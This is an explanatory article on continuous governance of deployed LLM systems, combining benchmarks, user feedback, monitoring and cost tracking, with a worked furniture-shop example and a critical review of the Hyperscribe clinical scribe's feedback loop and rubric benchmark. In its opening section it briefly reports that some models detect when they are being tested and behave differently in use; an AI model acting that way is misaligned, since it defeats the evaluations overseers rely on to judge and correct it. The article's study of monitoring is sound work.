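# Continuous governance of deployed AI systems: combining benchmark tests, user feedback, operational monitoring and cost tracking

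## What is a continuous governance cycle?

A continuous governance cycle is a repeating routine for managing an AI system that people already use. The organisation that runs the system monitors how it behaves, decides what to change, tests the changed version and releases it if the results are good enough. It then monitors the new version in the same way. Most recent writing on the subject concerns systems built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that draft doctors' notes. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive.

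The evidence comes from four channels: benchmark tests, user feedback, operational monitoring and cost tracking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, which the organisation runs on every candidate version. The organisation also needs a release gate, a rule for deciding from the test results whether to release a candidate to users.

### Why one test before launch is not enough

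Organisations now commonly test AI systems before launch. These tests are useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons to keep checking the systems after launch. Tests under controlled conditions cannot reproduce everything that real users do. A language model may also answer the same request differently on two occasions, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee one in use. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

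Those limits apply from the first day. Others appear later, because the system that passed the test does not stay the same.

Changes to the model are the hardest to see. Many organisations rent access to a model that runs on a provider's computers, sending requests to a fixed address, or endpoint. The provider can change the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), its safety rules or the systems that run it without changing the address or the model's name. This is called a silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. This measure is strict, because stray formatting around correct code is enough to stop it running, but any product that ran GPT-4's output directly would still have broken.

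*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often models change. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is often a word or part of one. The researchers requested a single token every hour from 189 endpoints, run by 10 providers, for more than four months, and looked for shifts in the probabilities beyond normal fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to be stable. The shifts suggest that a customer who tested one of those 29 endpoints in January could have been using something different by May, though they do not show that the answers got worse.

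Users and their questions change too. Unintended change over time is called drift, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a furniture shop starts selling garden benches and customers begin to ask about rot. In concept drift, the right answer to an old question changes, perhaps because the shop has shortened its return period. People also adapt to the system itself. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to document the way users change their behaviour after working with such systems for a while.

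Then there is everything around the model. A deployed system has at least six parts that someone can change.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes the replies | The provider replaces it with a newer version |
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every request | A team member adds "keep answers short" |
| Retrieval | A search step that finds documents for the model to draw on | Someone uploads a new returns policy |
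| Code | Ordinary software that connects the parts and carries out actions | A developer changes how the system looks up orders |
| Interface | The screens and buttons that users see | A designer moves the "talk to a person" button |
| Settings | Adjustable values and limits | A manager lowers the largest refund the assistant may offer |

Several of these changes would not look like software changes in a review of the product's code. They also affect one another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, calls this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. In one of its examples, a silent update that corrects a faulty input can make a model's output worse, because the model had learned to work around the fault.

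### Evaluation and governance

An evaluation measures how good a system is at one moment. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses "governance" to mean the continuing work of managing a system so that it performs better over time and across conditions. The system in the paper, Hyperscribe, drafts clinical records. Requiring better performance is a little too strict, because an organisation that keeps a good system good while its model, users and documents change is surely governing it too.

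A system can score well in evaluation and still be poorly governed. One system may score 95% on an excellent test while nobody reads the complaints about it. Another may score 70% but be better governed, because its owners know which cases fail, are fixing the largest group of them, and will notice if the fix does harm. Governance still needs evaluation, because without repeatable scores nobody can tell whether version 8 improves on version 7.

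*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) presents a similar loop as a series of questions about what happened, whether the AI system caused it, whether an outsider can check the evidence, how much confidence the evidence deserves, and whether it still applies today. No launch test, however careful, can show whether the evidence still applies today. When an answer becomes doubtful, the organisation acts, for instance by testing again, retraining the model or returning users to an earlier version (a rollback), and the action yields new observations.

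"Governance" also commonly covers committees, legal duties and sign-offs, which can be part of the cycle. For example, under the scheme in *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026), an update to a model, prompt, retrieval system or set of policy rules must pass evaluation tests, be approved and have monitoring ready before deployment.

### The four channels

Benchmark tests produce a score for each test case and each version of the system. Evaluators often score free-text output against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "states the correct return period". The evaluator may be a person or an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first one's output.

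User feedback consists of ratings, comments and complaints from people using the live system. An entry is most useful when it links to the conversation that prompted it, so staff can look up what happened.

Operational monitoring is the continuous measurement of the running system. It covers errors, retries (automatic second attempts after a failure), shifts in inputs or outputs, and latency, which is the time a user waits for a response. Teams often report latency as a median and a 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses arrive. These can differ widely. For the step that delayed Hyperscribe most, Shah and colleagues measured a median of 5.9 seconds and a 95th percentile of 16.3 seconds. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after deployment. Their six categories include security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people, which have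 no separate channels in the four-part scheme.

Cost tracking records what the system and its testing cost in computing and in people's time, including the hours staff spend writing test cases. Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. For OpenAI's o3 model, Shah and colleagues give prices of $8 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens.

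### One turn of the cycle

A fictional furniture shop has a chat assistant that handles 4,000 conversations a day. The assistant uses a hosted model, a prompt and a search over the shop's help articles.

**Signal.** In the first week of March, bad ratings on answers about returns rise from the usual 10 or so to 45. One customer writes that the chat promised 30 days for returns, but the shop allows 14. Monitoring also shows that the share of returns conversations in which the customer asks for a human has risen from 12% to 19%.

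**Diagnosis.** Staff read the 45 logged conversations. In 38 of them, the search step had found an article from before the shop cut its return period on 1 March, and the model had repeated it accurately. The other seven customers got the right answer but disliked it. The fault was therefore in retrieval, and rewriting the prompt would not have fixed it.

**Candidate change.** The shop keeps hundreds of articles in several versions, so deleting this one would fix only this case, and the next policy change would cause the same problem. An engineer instead alters the search so that it always prefers the newest version. The team changes nothing else, because GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends changing one major variable at a time so that the cause of any improvement is clear. For the same reason, the team records which prompt, model, test set and configuration it is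 using.

The shop's benchmark has 400 cases. Staff add 20 more from the complaints and run both the current version and the candidate on all 420. The current version passes 361 (86%) and the candidate passes 376 (90%). On the 60 returns cases, passes rise from 33 to 54. On the 50 warranty cases, they fall from 46 to 40, because a warranty depends on the terms at the time of purchase and the newest article is often the wrong one.

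**Release decision.** Before the run, the team set three conditions for release: the total must not fall, no topic may lose more than two cases, and 95th-percentile latency must stay under six seconds. The candidate has a higher total but breaks the second condition because of its warranty result. This is a regression, a change that makes the system worse at something it did before. The engineer narrows the change to articles about returns. The next candidate passes 382 cases, with warranties back at 46 and latency at 5.1 seconds, and the team approves it.

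In a **staged release**, the shop first gives the new version to 10% of customers, so that a mistake would reach few people. It picks those customers at random, so it can also run an A/B test, which compares two groups using different versions over the same period. In a week the new version handles about 2,800 conversations, including about 420 about returns. Customers ask for a human in 12% of these returns conversations, compared with 19% in the other group. No other measure gets worse, so the team moves all customers to the new version and keeps the old one ready for a rollback.

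**New signals.** Complaints about returns drop, but then a few customers report a different problem. Those who bought before 1 March still have 30 days to return their purchases, but the assistant now tells them they have 14. None of the 420 test cases covers a purchase made before the change, so staff write some, and the second cycle begins.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as two loops, an inner one of development and testing and an outer one of live use. Failures from the outer loop are added to the inner loop's automatic tests, with the aim of making test scores a better predictor of live performance.

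### Where the idea comes from

The cycle predates AI. In a 1939 book on industrial quality control, Walter Shewhart described mass production as specification, production and inspection, and argued that the three steps should form a circle. *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces what followed. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind Shewhart's book, took a four-step version to Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and find out what users think. Japanese executives reportedly recast this as plan-do-check-act, though nobody has established which ones.

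Deming disowned the plan-do-check-act cycle, calling it a "corruption" in a 1990 letter, and in 1993 he published his own version as plan-do-study-act. He objected partly because "check" in English means to hold back. A governance cycle for AI includes both checking, when the release gate holds versions back, and study in Deming's sense, when people read complaints and logs to find out why something failed.

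Software engineers built a similar loop. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the field was settling on DevOps, which combines software development with the running of live systems. *Continuous Delivery* (Farley and Humble, 2010) explains how to automate building, testing and deployment so that a team can release small changes reliably. A web article of the same name (2013) distinguishes this from continuous deployment, in which every change that gets through the pipeline goes live automatically. With continuous delivery, the team can release at any time but may choose to wait. The article also describes a staged release, in which a retailer opened a new online system to its employees, then to invited customers, then to everybody.

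Machine learning made this harder because data and models change as well as code. *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* (Sato, Wider and Windheuser, 2019) extended the method to all three. In its sales forecasting example, an automatic test stops any new model whose error rate exceeds a set limit. It also calls for a rollback process and for logs of live predictions that people can use to prepare new training data.

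Language models add two difficulties. First, a reply to a customer has no single correct wording, so evaluators use rubrics and LLM judges instead of measuring the error directly, as they would for a sales forecast. Second, the model often belongs to another company, which can change it without asking the organization that deploys it. Rao and colleagues think the older tools cover only a small part of the monitoring that advanced AI systems require. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier published case in which a single system combined all four channels with controlled testing of changes.

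## How did one clinical AI system run the whole cycle?

Hyperscribe is an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the written record. Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company, develops it to work inside its electronic health record (EHR) system, the software a medical practice uses to keep patients' charts. Sohail (2025), in *Canvas Medical Launches Hyperscribe, an Open Source AI Copilot for Clinicians*, reported the public launch in March 2025.

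Shah and colleagues describe the use of Hyperscribe over about three months, from September to December 2025. Clinicians commented on it while seeing real patients. The developers looked into the comments and changed the system, and they ran seven versions of it on a benchmark of 823 cases.

Hyperscribe processes audio in short segments during the visit, whereas a conventional scribe writes a single note afterwards. It produces commands, each of which is one specific update to the chart, such as adding a diagnosis, ordering a blood test or recording an allergy. Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* listed 34 supported commands in November 2025.

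### From sound to chart in four stages

Suppose a patient says that she has slept badly for three weeks and that her father had bipolar disorder.

In the first stage, a speech-to-text service transcribes the audio and labels each utterance with a time and speaker. The service also receives the end of the previous segment's transcript to maintain continuity between segments.

In the second stage, a language model reads the transcript and picks out instructions. Each instruction is one thing to record, with an identifier, a type that matches one of the commands, and some free text. Here the model should produce one instruction about the patient's sleep and another, of the type FamilyHistory, about her father. A simple consultation needs only one request to the model, but in a complicated one Hyperscribe looks for instructions one section of the note at a time, which keeps each request small.

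The third stage fills in the fields that each command requires, such as which relative had which condition. Other services look up the standard codes for diseases and drugs. The model receives the patient's basic details at this stage but not her medical history. The developers left the history out because a model given an old diagnosis may write it into today's record even though nobody has mentioned it.

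The fourth stage turns the completed fields into commands the EHR can carry out. The model first sees the full chart at this stage, including entries from other sources, such as a blood pressure reading that a medical assistant typed in. The system can also revise earlier commands based on later segments. For example, if the patient mentions near the end of the visit that she takes steroids, the system can amend the entry about her sleep.

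*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper about the benchmark, counts logging as a fifth stage. When a practice has audit logging on, Hyperscribe stores every prompt and response under a label for the stage, along with the time taken, the number of tokens and the model's settings.

These logs let an engineer locate a fault by finding the earliest stage that received good input and produced bad output. For example, the chart might list a relative's bipolar disorder as the patient's own. If the transcript is wrong, the fault is in the first stage. If the transcript is right but the instruction describes the patient as bipolar, the fault is in the second. If the instruction is correct but the field contains the wrong relative, the fault is in the third. If the fields are correct but end up in the wrong part of the chart, the fault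 is in the fourth. Starting at the faulty command and patching the last stage would often leave the original error in place, because information that a scribe distorts early may carry forward into every later step, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*.

A logged transcript doesn't show whether the speech-to-text service misheard the patient, so checking the first stage requires a recording or someone who remembers the conversation.

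Shah and colleagues call this property governability and argue that developers have to design it in from the start. A scribe that turns audio into finished prose in one step gives its engineers little to inspect. That part of their argument is convincing, but two of the further benefits they describe are less certain.

They write that Hyperscribe avoids entirely new kinds of error because it can produce only predefined commands, which the software validates against the chart. The restriction prevents some strange behaviour, but a command of a permitted type can still contain a false statement. For example, a well-formed entry could list a patient as having an illness that her father had.

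They also write that the team could change one stage's prompt without re-validating the others. But the third stage works on the second stage's output, and rewriting the second stage's prompt may change how the instructions are worded or divided, which is another case of the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" problem. The team's own rule that every change to the system must go through the full benchmark is safer.

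### One complaint, from report to fix

One clinician praised the history section of a note but added that "it misattributed her discussion of her dad's psychiatric issues as her issues". A later doctor who trusted that entry might treat the patient for an illness she never had. The error is also easy to miss because, as Kuhn points out, a note that records family history as the patient's own can still read naturally.

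Hyperscribe shares this problem with at least one other company's scribe. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used that scribe at the University of California, Irvine. Some had seen it record a spouse's transplant status as the patient's.

Canvas's team traced the complaint to the second stage, where the prompt was vague about how to recognise speakers. The developers rewrote the prompt to distinguish explicitly between patients, clinicians and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling speakers apart. According to Shah and colleagues, the repair took one release cycle.

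Eight comments in the whole period concerned misattribution. Shah and colleagues write in one place that such comments dropped to two after the changes, which would mean there were six before. In another place, they write that these comments were "effectively eliminated".

The team's investigation of the error is the best part of the paper, but it is weaker as evidence that the repair worked, partly because the team made two changes at once and cannot tell which one helped. The repair also seems poorly matched to the complaint. According to the clinician's wording, the patient herself was speaking, so even with a perfect speaker label the model would still have had to work out that she was talking about her father. Better speaker recognition helps when a relative in the room or the clinician describes their own health. It would not obviously help here, unless the new prompt also instructed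 the model to check whom a statement was about.

A direct test would have been to run the transcript of that consultation through the old and new prompts, several times each, and compare the entries. Shah and colleagues do not report doing this. The transcript would also have made a good permanent addition to the benchmark.

### What the 107 comments contained

The team sorted the comments into five themes. Some comments fell under more than one, so the counts add up to 116.

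| Theme | Comments | Share of 107 | Typical content | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command generation failures | 42 | 39.3% | Treatment plans too brief; gaps in questionnaires | New method for finding instructions, restructured fields, better prompts |
| System strengths | 26 | 24.3% | Praise, mostly for the narrative sections | None needed |
| Workflow and session control | 22 | 20.6% | No way to stop a paused recording without resuming it | New Play, Pause and Stop buttons and a status indicator |
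| Wrong level of detail | 18 | 16.8% | Notes close to a transcript, or too compressed | Prompts that users can customise |
| Speaker misattribution | 8 | 7.5% | One person's history given to another | New prompt and speech-to-text service |

In their conclusion, Shah and colleagues say that all five themes describe failures and that each led to engineering work, but one of the themes is praise.

Each investigation could end in one of six ways. The team could improve a prompt or the code. It could ask the customer for more information if nobody was sure what the system should have done, or educate the customer if the system had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. It could also log a feature request, open a longer investigation into a complex technical problem, or set up a customisation that one organisation needed.

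Excluding praise, the themes cover 90 mentions of a problem or a wish, but the published table lists only 19 outcomes: seven of customer education, six improvements, four customisations and two feature requests. One improvement can address many complaints, so the team did not necessarily ignore the rest. But with so few outcomes listed, a reader can follow only a few complaints from start to finish.

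Half of the six improvements concerned the session controls. Two dealt with command generation and one with misattribution.

Customer education also makes it harder to tell whether fewer complaints mean better notes. Five of the seven instances were about the level of detail in notes. A clinician who finds the notes too wordy may stop complaining after learning that the system is meant to work that way, even though the notes are no better.

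For other clinicians, the solution was a custom prompt. Canvas Medical's *How to customize Hyperscribe prompts* explains that users can write their own directions for five commands, for example to number the items in a treatment plan, and then tick a box to publish the new prompt. This is a sensible way to handle matters of taste, since two good doctors may want very different notes of the same visit. It also lets practices change the system's behavior on their own.

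### How large was the shift in the comments?

The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues present this shift as evidence that the cycle works.

The percentages are shares of the comments, so they do not directly measure how often Hyperscribe failed. A failure rate is the number of faulty notes divided by the number of consultations, and the paper reports neither number. If clinicians sent in more praise while the system made just as many mistakes, the share of comments reporting errors would still fall.

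The text does not give monthly totals either, but the percentages narrow them down. With only 107 comments altogether, September's two percentages are possible only if that month's total was a multiple of 14, such as 11 errors and 2 positive comments out of 14. December's total must have been a multiple of 20, such as 6 errors and 9 positive comments out of 20. If the positive comments are the same 26 that appear in the table of themes, December had at most 40 comments.

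So the shift may be based on as few as 34 comments. The published percentages would be the same whether the totals were 14 and 20, with reports of errors falling from 11 to 6, or 14 and 40, with reports of errors rising from 11 to 12.

Chance does not explain the shift very well. Even with the smallest totals, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 75 times if every comment were independent. But the comments probably were not independent, because one irritated or delighted clinician can send several.

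Shah and colleagues also see the move from reporting errors to requesting new features as a good sign. The percentages are consistent with such a move, since comments that were neither errors nor praise rose from about 7% of the total in September to 25% in December. People tend to ask for extras once the basics work, but they may also ask for features they have always wanted once someone starts answering their messages.

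### Seven versions on the benchmark

The team generated ten notes for each of the 823 cases, or 8,230 notes per version. An LLM judge scored each note from 0% to 100% against a rubric for that case. In the table below, a quarter of the notes scored below the lower quartile, half below the median and three quarters below the upper quartile.

| Version | Main change | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
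|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control baseline | None (the reference point) | 54.2% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| 2. Next branch | Prompts and guardrails | 50.7% | 83.9% | 90.0% |
| 3. JSON schema | Structure of the fields | 50.0% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| 4. Hierarchical detection | Finding instructions section by section | 58.5% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| 5. Model updates | Newer language models | 81.0% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
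| 6. Model switching | Smaller models for simple steps, to save money | 81.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| 7. Prompt minimisation | Shorter prompts, to save money | 80.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

After three rounds of engineering, the median score was unchanged or slightly lower. The team then moved to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose by 11 points. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than prompts or restructured fields alone. Cost tracking led to the last two versions, for which the team used the benchmark instead to check that cheaper notes were no worse.

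This is hard to reconcile with the comments. Clinicians had complained most about thin treatment plans. The team restructured the fields and introduced a decision-tree method for finding instructions, and Shah and colleagues report that complaints about plans then almost disappeared. Versions 3 and 4 seem to contain much the same changes, yet their medians are the lowest of the seven.

Part of the explanation is that the median hardly changes when only the worst notes improve. The lower quartile rose from 50.0% in version 3 to 58.5% in version 4, by far the largest change among the first four versions. Clinicians are more likely to report a bad note than an average one, so a fix that mainly improved bad notes could please them while barely changing the median.

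The benchmark was also weak in the areas users were unhappy with. Shah and colleagues report in the companion paper that the clinicians who wrote the benchmark's criteria found treatment plans and speaker attribution among the hardest things to put into words. One clinician called the criteria "very generic", mostly for treatment plans. Under generic criteria, a one-sentence plan may score nearly as many points as a thorough one.

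Other repairs, such as a better speech-to-text service or new buttons, could not change the benchmark score because each case begins with a finished transcript that has speaker labels. The benchmark measured how faithfully Hyperscribe recorded a given conversation, averaged over many kinds of visit. A small number of clinicians wrote the comments, which covered whatever annoyed or pleased them enough to write down, from the buttons to the finished chart.

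A less flattering possibility is that the benchmark was accurate, the early repairs achieved little, and the newer models made users happier.

### What did the gate decide?

Canvas Medical's *How We Govern Clinical AI* (2026) says "No change ships without quantitative evidence." This may well be true of the prompts and models inside the pipeline, but it is hard to see how it could cover the new buttons, the change of speech-to-text service or the prompts that customers publish themselves, unless the company tested those in some other way.

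Shah and colleagues explain that the team compared each version's scores with those of earlier versions to see whether quality had improved, held steady or declined. They don't report a minimum required score, a limit on how far a score could fall, or any version that the team rejected.

Version 3 shows why teams should agree on a release rule beforehand. Its median was only 0.4 points below the baseline, but its lower quartile was 4.2 points below. This could be noise, or the weakest notes could have become worse. A rule would have settled whether version 3 could go to users. Without one, a team that has spent weeks on a change can find a way to interpret the numbers that justifies releasing it.

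The medians also combine notes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which each produced half the notes for each version. A change could improve the notes from one supplier's models and worsen those from the other's while the combined median stayed level.

### Did the repairs make users happier?

Shah and colleagues report no A/B test or other comparison group, so anything else that changed during the autumn could explain the shift.

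The newer models are the obvious candidate, given their effect on the benchmark scores. If they reached users between September and December, complaints about thin plans might have fallen even if the team had done nothing about them. Shah and colleagues do not say when each version went live. Testing a better model and then adopting it is part of good governance, but it is different from improving the system in response to clinicians' comments.

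The users may have changed as well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent engaged "power users". According to Canvas Medical's *How do I enable Hyperscribe in Canvas?*, practices could start with a trial and then apply separately to use Hyperscribe in production. A practice that disliked the trial had no reason to apply, so its complaints would have stopped. The remaining users would have been happier with the system and would have had time to learn what it does well.

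Shah and colleagues date the key release to November 2024 in their results and November 2025 in their discussion. The later date must be right, because a release in November 2024 would have come before the product's public launch and ten months before the first of the comments it supposedly answered. Screenshots from 12 and 13 November 2025 on Canvas's help page about custom prompts also fit the later date. The error is probably only a misprint, but the whole before-and-after comparison depends on that date. The later date also leaves only a few weeks of comments from after the release.

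Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical as employees or contractors, and the company paid for the clinicians' work on the benchmark, in which the other five authors took part. They disclose all this, and it is normal for the people who run a system to write about it, since nobody else has the logs. The code is public, and the team has released the benchmark's cases and criteria, so outsiders can check the scores more easily than the account of the comments.

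Shah and colleagues answer at least some of these doubts. They concede that 107 comments is a small sample and that the themes are not a complete list of what can go wrong. But they say they are asking only whether the loop works, and the comments do not need to represent every possible failure to answer that.

This is a fair reply to the complaint about sample size, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a team can take a comment, find the stage at fault and change it. But their abstract also calls continuous governance "both achievable and effective", and "effective" means that it made patients' records more accurate. To show that, they would need to know how often the notes were wrong before and after.

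Such a count is difficult because the result depends heavily on how errors are judged. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on how strict a standard was applied. Changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Canvas could still have learned a lot by drawing 100 notes at random in September and another 100 in December, mixing them, and having the same reviewers check them all under the same instructions. The difference between the months would have been meaningful even if the absolute rate was debatable.

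Buyers, as well as developers, can commission that sort of check. The purchasing agency Supply Ontario assessed 20 AI scribes and found that every one produced some incorrect medical information, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity*.

### The rare report that matters most

Shah and colleagues illustrate the outcome "investigation issue created" with the example "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". Presumably, information about one patient had appeared in another patient's record. They give no further details, such as how many patients were affected, whether anyone was harmed or whether the team ever found the cause. None of the 19 outcomes in their table of themes belongs to this category, so the example may not have come from the 107 comments.

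Different faults can cause such a mix-up. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues described a nurse coming into the room with a message about another patient's chemotherapy order. The scribe recorded the exchange and added it to the note of the patient in the room. To prevent this, the clinician could pause the recording, or the developer could train the system to recognise interruptions.

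Ordinary software can mix up patients even when no language model is involved. Canvas Medical's *Changelog* (2026) for 18 November describes a fault in the company's record system, which is separate from Hyperscribe. If a clinician reviewed one patient's report and then approved a refill or reviewed a document from another patient's chart, the system could add the new entry to the first patient's note. Improving a prompt would not have fixed this fault, and a benchmark like Hyperscribe's would not have revealed it, because each case contains only one patient's conversation and history.

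Putting information in the wrong patient's chart can do far more harm than writing a wordy note. If a penicillin allergy goes into the wrong chart, one patient may miss out on a useful drug, and the other may receive a dangerous one. The error also exposes one patient's private information to someone who has no right to see it. Klang (2026) adds that people copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input, so a small error can grow as it moves through a patient's record.

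The percentage of comments that report errors does not show how serious those errors are. Suppose that December had 20 comments, six of which reported errors. The error share is 30.0% whether all six are about brief treatment plans or five are about brief plans and the sixth is about a stranger's medication in a patient's chart. A team that watched only the monthly share would record the same encouraging result in both cases.

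Each report therefore needs a separate severity field, which someone with clinical knowledge fills in on the day the report arrives. The most severe reports should trigger an immediate investigation, and the team should publish a plain count of them next to the number of consultations. An unexplained mix-up between patients should stay open until somebody finds the cause, and it may justify a rollback by itself, even if every other figure improved that month.

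A severity rating would also change the order in which a team handles everyday problems. There were 22 complaints about workflow and session controls and 8 about misattribution. Shah and colleagues recognised that the misattribution complaints were "clinically significant", and the team fixed the problem quickly. A less attentive team that ranked problems by number of complaints would have put workflow and session controls first.

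## What can a benchmark show, and what does it miss?

The comments on Hyperscribe came from different consultations each month, so they could not show how December's version would have handled September's patients. A benchmark makes that comparison possible. The team runs every version on the same cases and scores the results in the same way, so easier patients cannot explain a rise in the score.

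Repeating the same benchmark tasks is most useful for finding regressions, since users rarely report that something still works. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on the same tasks while giving them more and more tools, written skills and specialist helpers. Some agents began to fail tasks they had solved before, although the underlying models had not changed. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks dropped by 34.7%. Error counts from live use might also have risen, but users could have started asking for harder things, and only repeated tasks could rule that out.

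### How Hyperscribe's benchmark scores a note

Each of the 823 cases contains a conversation transcript, the patient's note as it stood when the conversation began, and the patient's longer medical history. Two clinicians separately wrote a rubric for each case. Every criterion starts with the words "Reward for" and has a whole-number weight that reflects its clinical importance. The clinicians chose most of the criteria themselves, but Shah and colleagues required every rubric to include one on whether the note covers the whole conversation and one on whether it avoids repeating what is already in the chart.

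An LLM judge reads the note and gives each criterion a satisfaction value from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). The score of note *n* under rubric *R* is then

$$S(n,R) = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \times 100$$

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is its satisfaction value. In words, multiply each weight by its satisfaction value, add up the results, divide by the sum of the weights and multiply by 100.

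A hypothetical rubric might have three criteria for a note on the patient who has slept badly and whose father had bipolar disorder. Note A is accurate but repeats part of her medication list. Note B has no repetition, but it records her father's bipolar disorder as her own.

| Reward for | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole conversation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recording the bipolar disorder as her father's | 4 | 1 | 0 |
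| Not repeating the chart | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Note A scores 9 of the 10 available points (4 + 4 + 1), or 90%. Note B scores 6 (4 + 0 + 2), or 60%.

These scores depend heavily on the weights. If the clinician had given the second criterion a weight of 1, the dangerous note and the harmless one would both have scored 6 out of 7, or 86%. Microsoft, which sells tools for building and testing AI agents, lists high totals that hide serious failures among the common problems with weighted rubrics. One alternative it suggests is a checklist on which the output must pass every applicable check. For a clinical system, it would be sensible to use both a weighted score for general quality and a separate pass-or-fail check for errors that could hurt someone.

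The formula also cannot subtract points. A note that includes an allergy nobody mentioned loses marks only if one of the criteria covers invented facts, and neither of the two compulsory criteria does.

### Checking the rubrics

Before writing a rubric, the clinician compared three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe had produced for the case, and picked the best and the worst. The judge later scored each note three times under the new rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

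Suppose the best note scores 90, 88 and 90, and the worst scores 60, 62 and 60. The rubric passes because the best note's lowest score, 88, is higher than the worst note's highest, 62. Now suppose the best note scores 90, 70 and 88, and the worst scores 60, 72 and 64. The best note still has a much higher average, about 83 to 65, but the rubric fails because 70 is lower than 72. If the judge applies a rubric this erratically, one unlucky run could reverse the order of two notes.

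The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics. Slightly more than half passed, and the team used 1,646 of them, two for each case. Under these rubrics, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9 points.

That gap is less impressive than it sounds because the team measured it only on rubrics that had passed the rule, and a rubric had to separate the two notes to pass. The clinicians had also seen both notes before writing the rubrics, so they could reward what the best note contained and the worst one lacked. One clinician told Shah and colleagues that some cases felt like a search for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

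A median gap of 82.9 points also means that in half the cases the worst note scored about 17% or less. Release decisions usually compare two versions that both write decent notes, and a rubric that can separate a good note from a terrible one may not separate those. Two clinicians had each picked a best and a worst note for every case, so the team could have run a harder test by scoring each clinician's pair with the other's rubric.

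### Do different rubrics agree?

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 model write one rubric per case from the same material, at a tiny fraction of the cost. These rubrics did not have to pass the best-and-worst rule. To test whether they could replace the clinicians' rubrics, the team ranked the ten notes for each case under each rubric and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau.

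Tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and the rankings either agree or disagree about which note in each pair is better. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, 32 agreements and 13 disagreements give a tau of 19/45, or 0.42.

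| Versions tested | Median tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Median tau, clinician's rubric and o3's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with o3's at least as well as they agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues conclude that teams should use rubrics written by models alongside those written by clinicians.

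But most of the convergence happened because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. Averaged over the versions in each row, the tau between clinicians fell by about 0.12, while the tau between clinicians and o3 rose by only about 0.06. Shah and colleagues explain the fall as "ceiling compression". By version 5 the median note scored about 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes had full marks. When ten notes score between 40% and 95%, two sensible rubrics will usually put them in a similar order. When nearly all of them score between 96% and 100%, the order depends on small differences, such as half a mark for a repeated medication, so two equally good rubrics can easily disagree, and notes that tie at 100% can't be ranked against each other.

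Inconsistency in the judge also matters more when scores are near the maximum. When the judge scored the same note twice under a clinician's rubric, the two scores were usually identical, but in 5% of cases they differed by 8 points or more. Meanwhile, the typical margin between the notes had shrunk from 17–24 points to 8 or 9.

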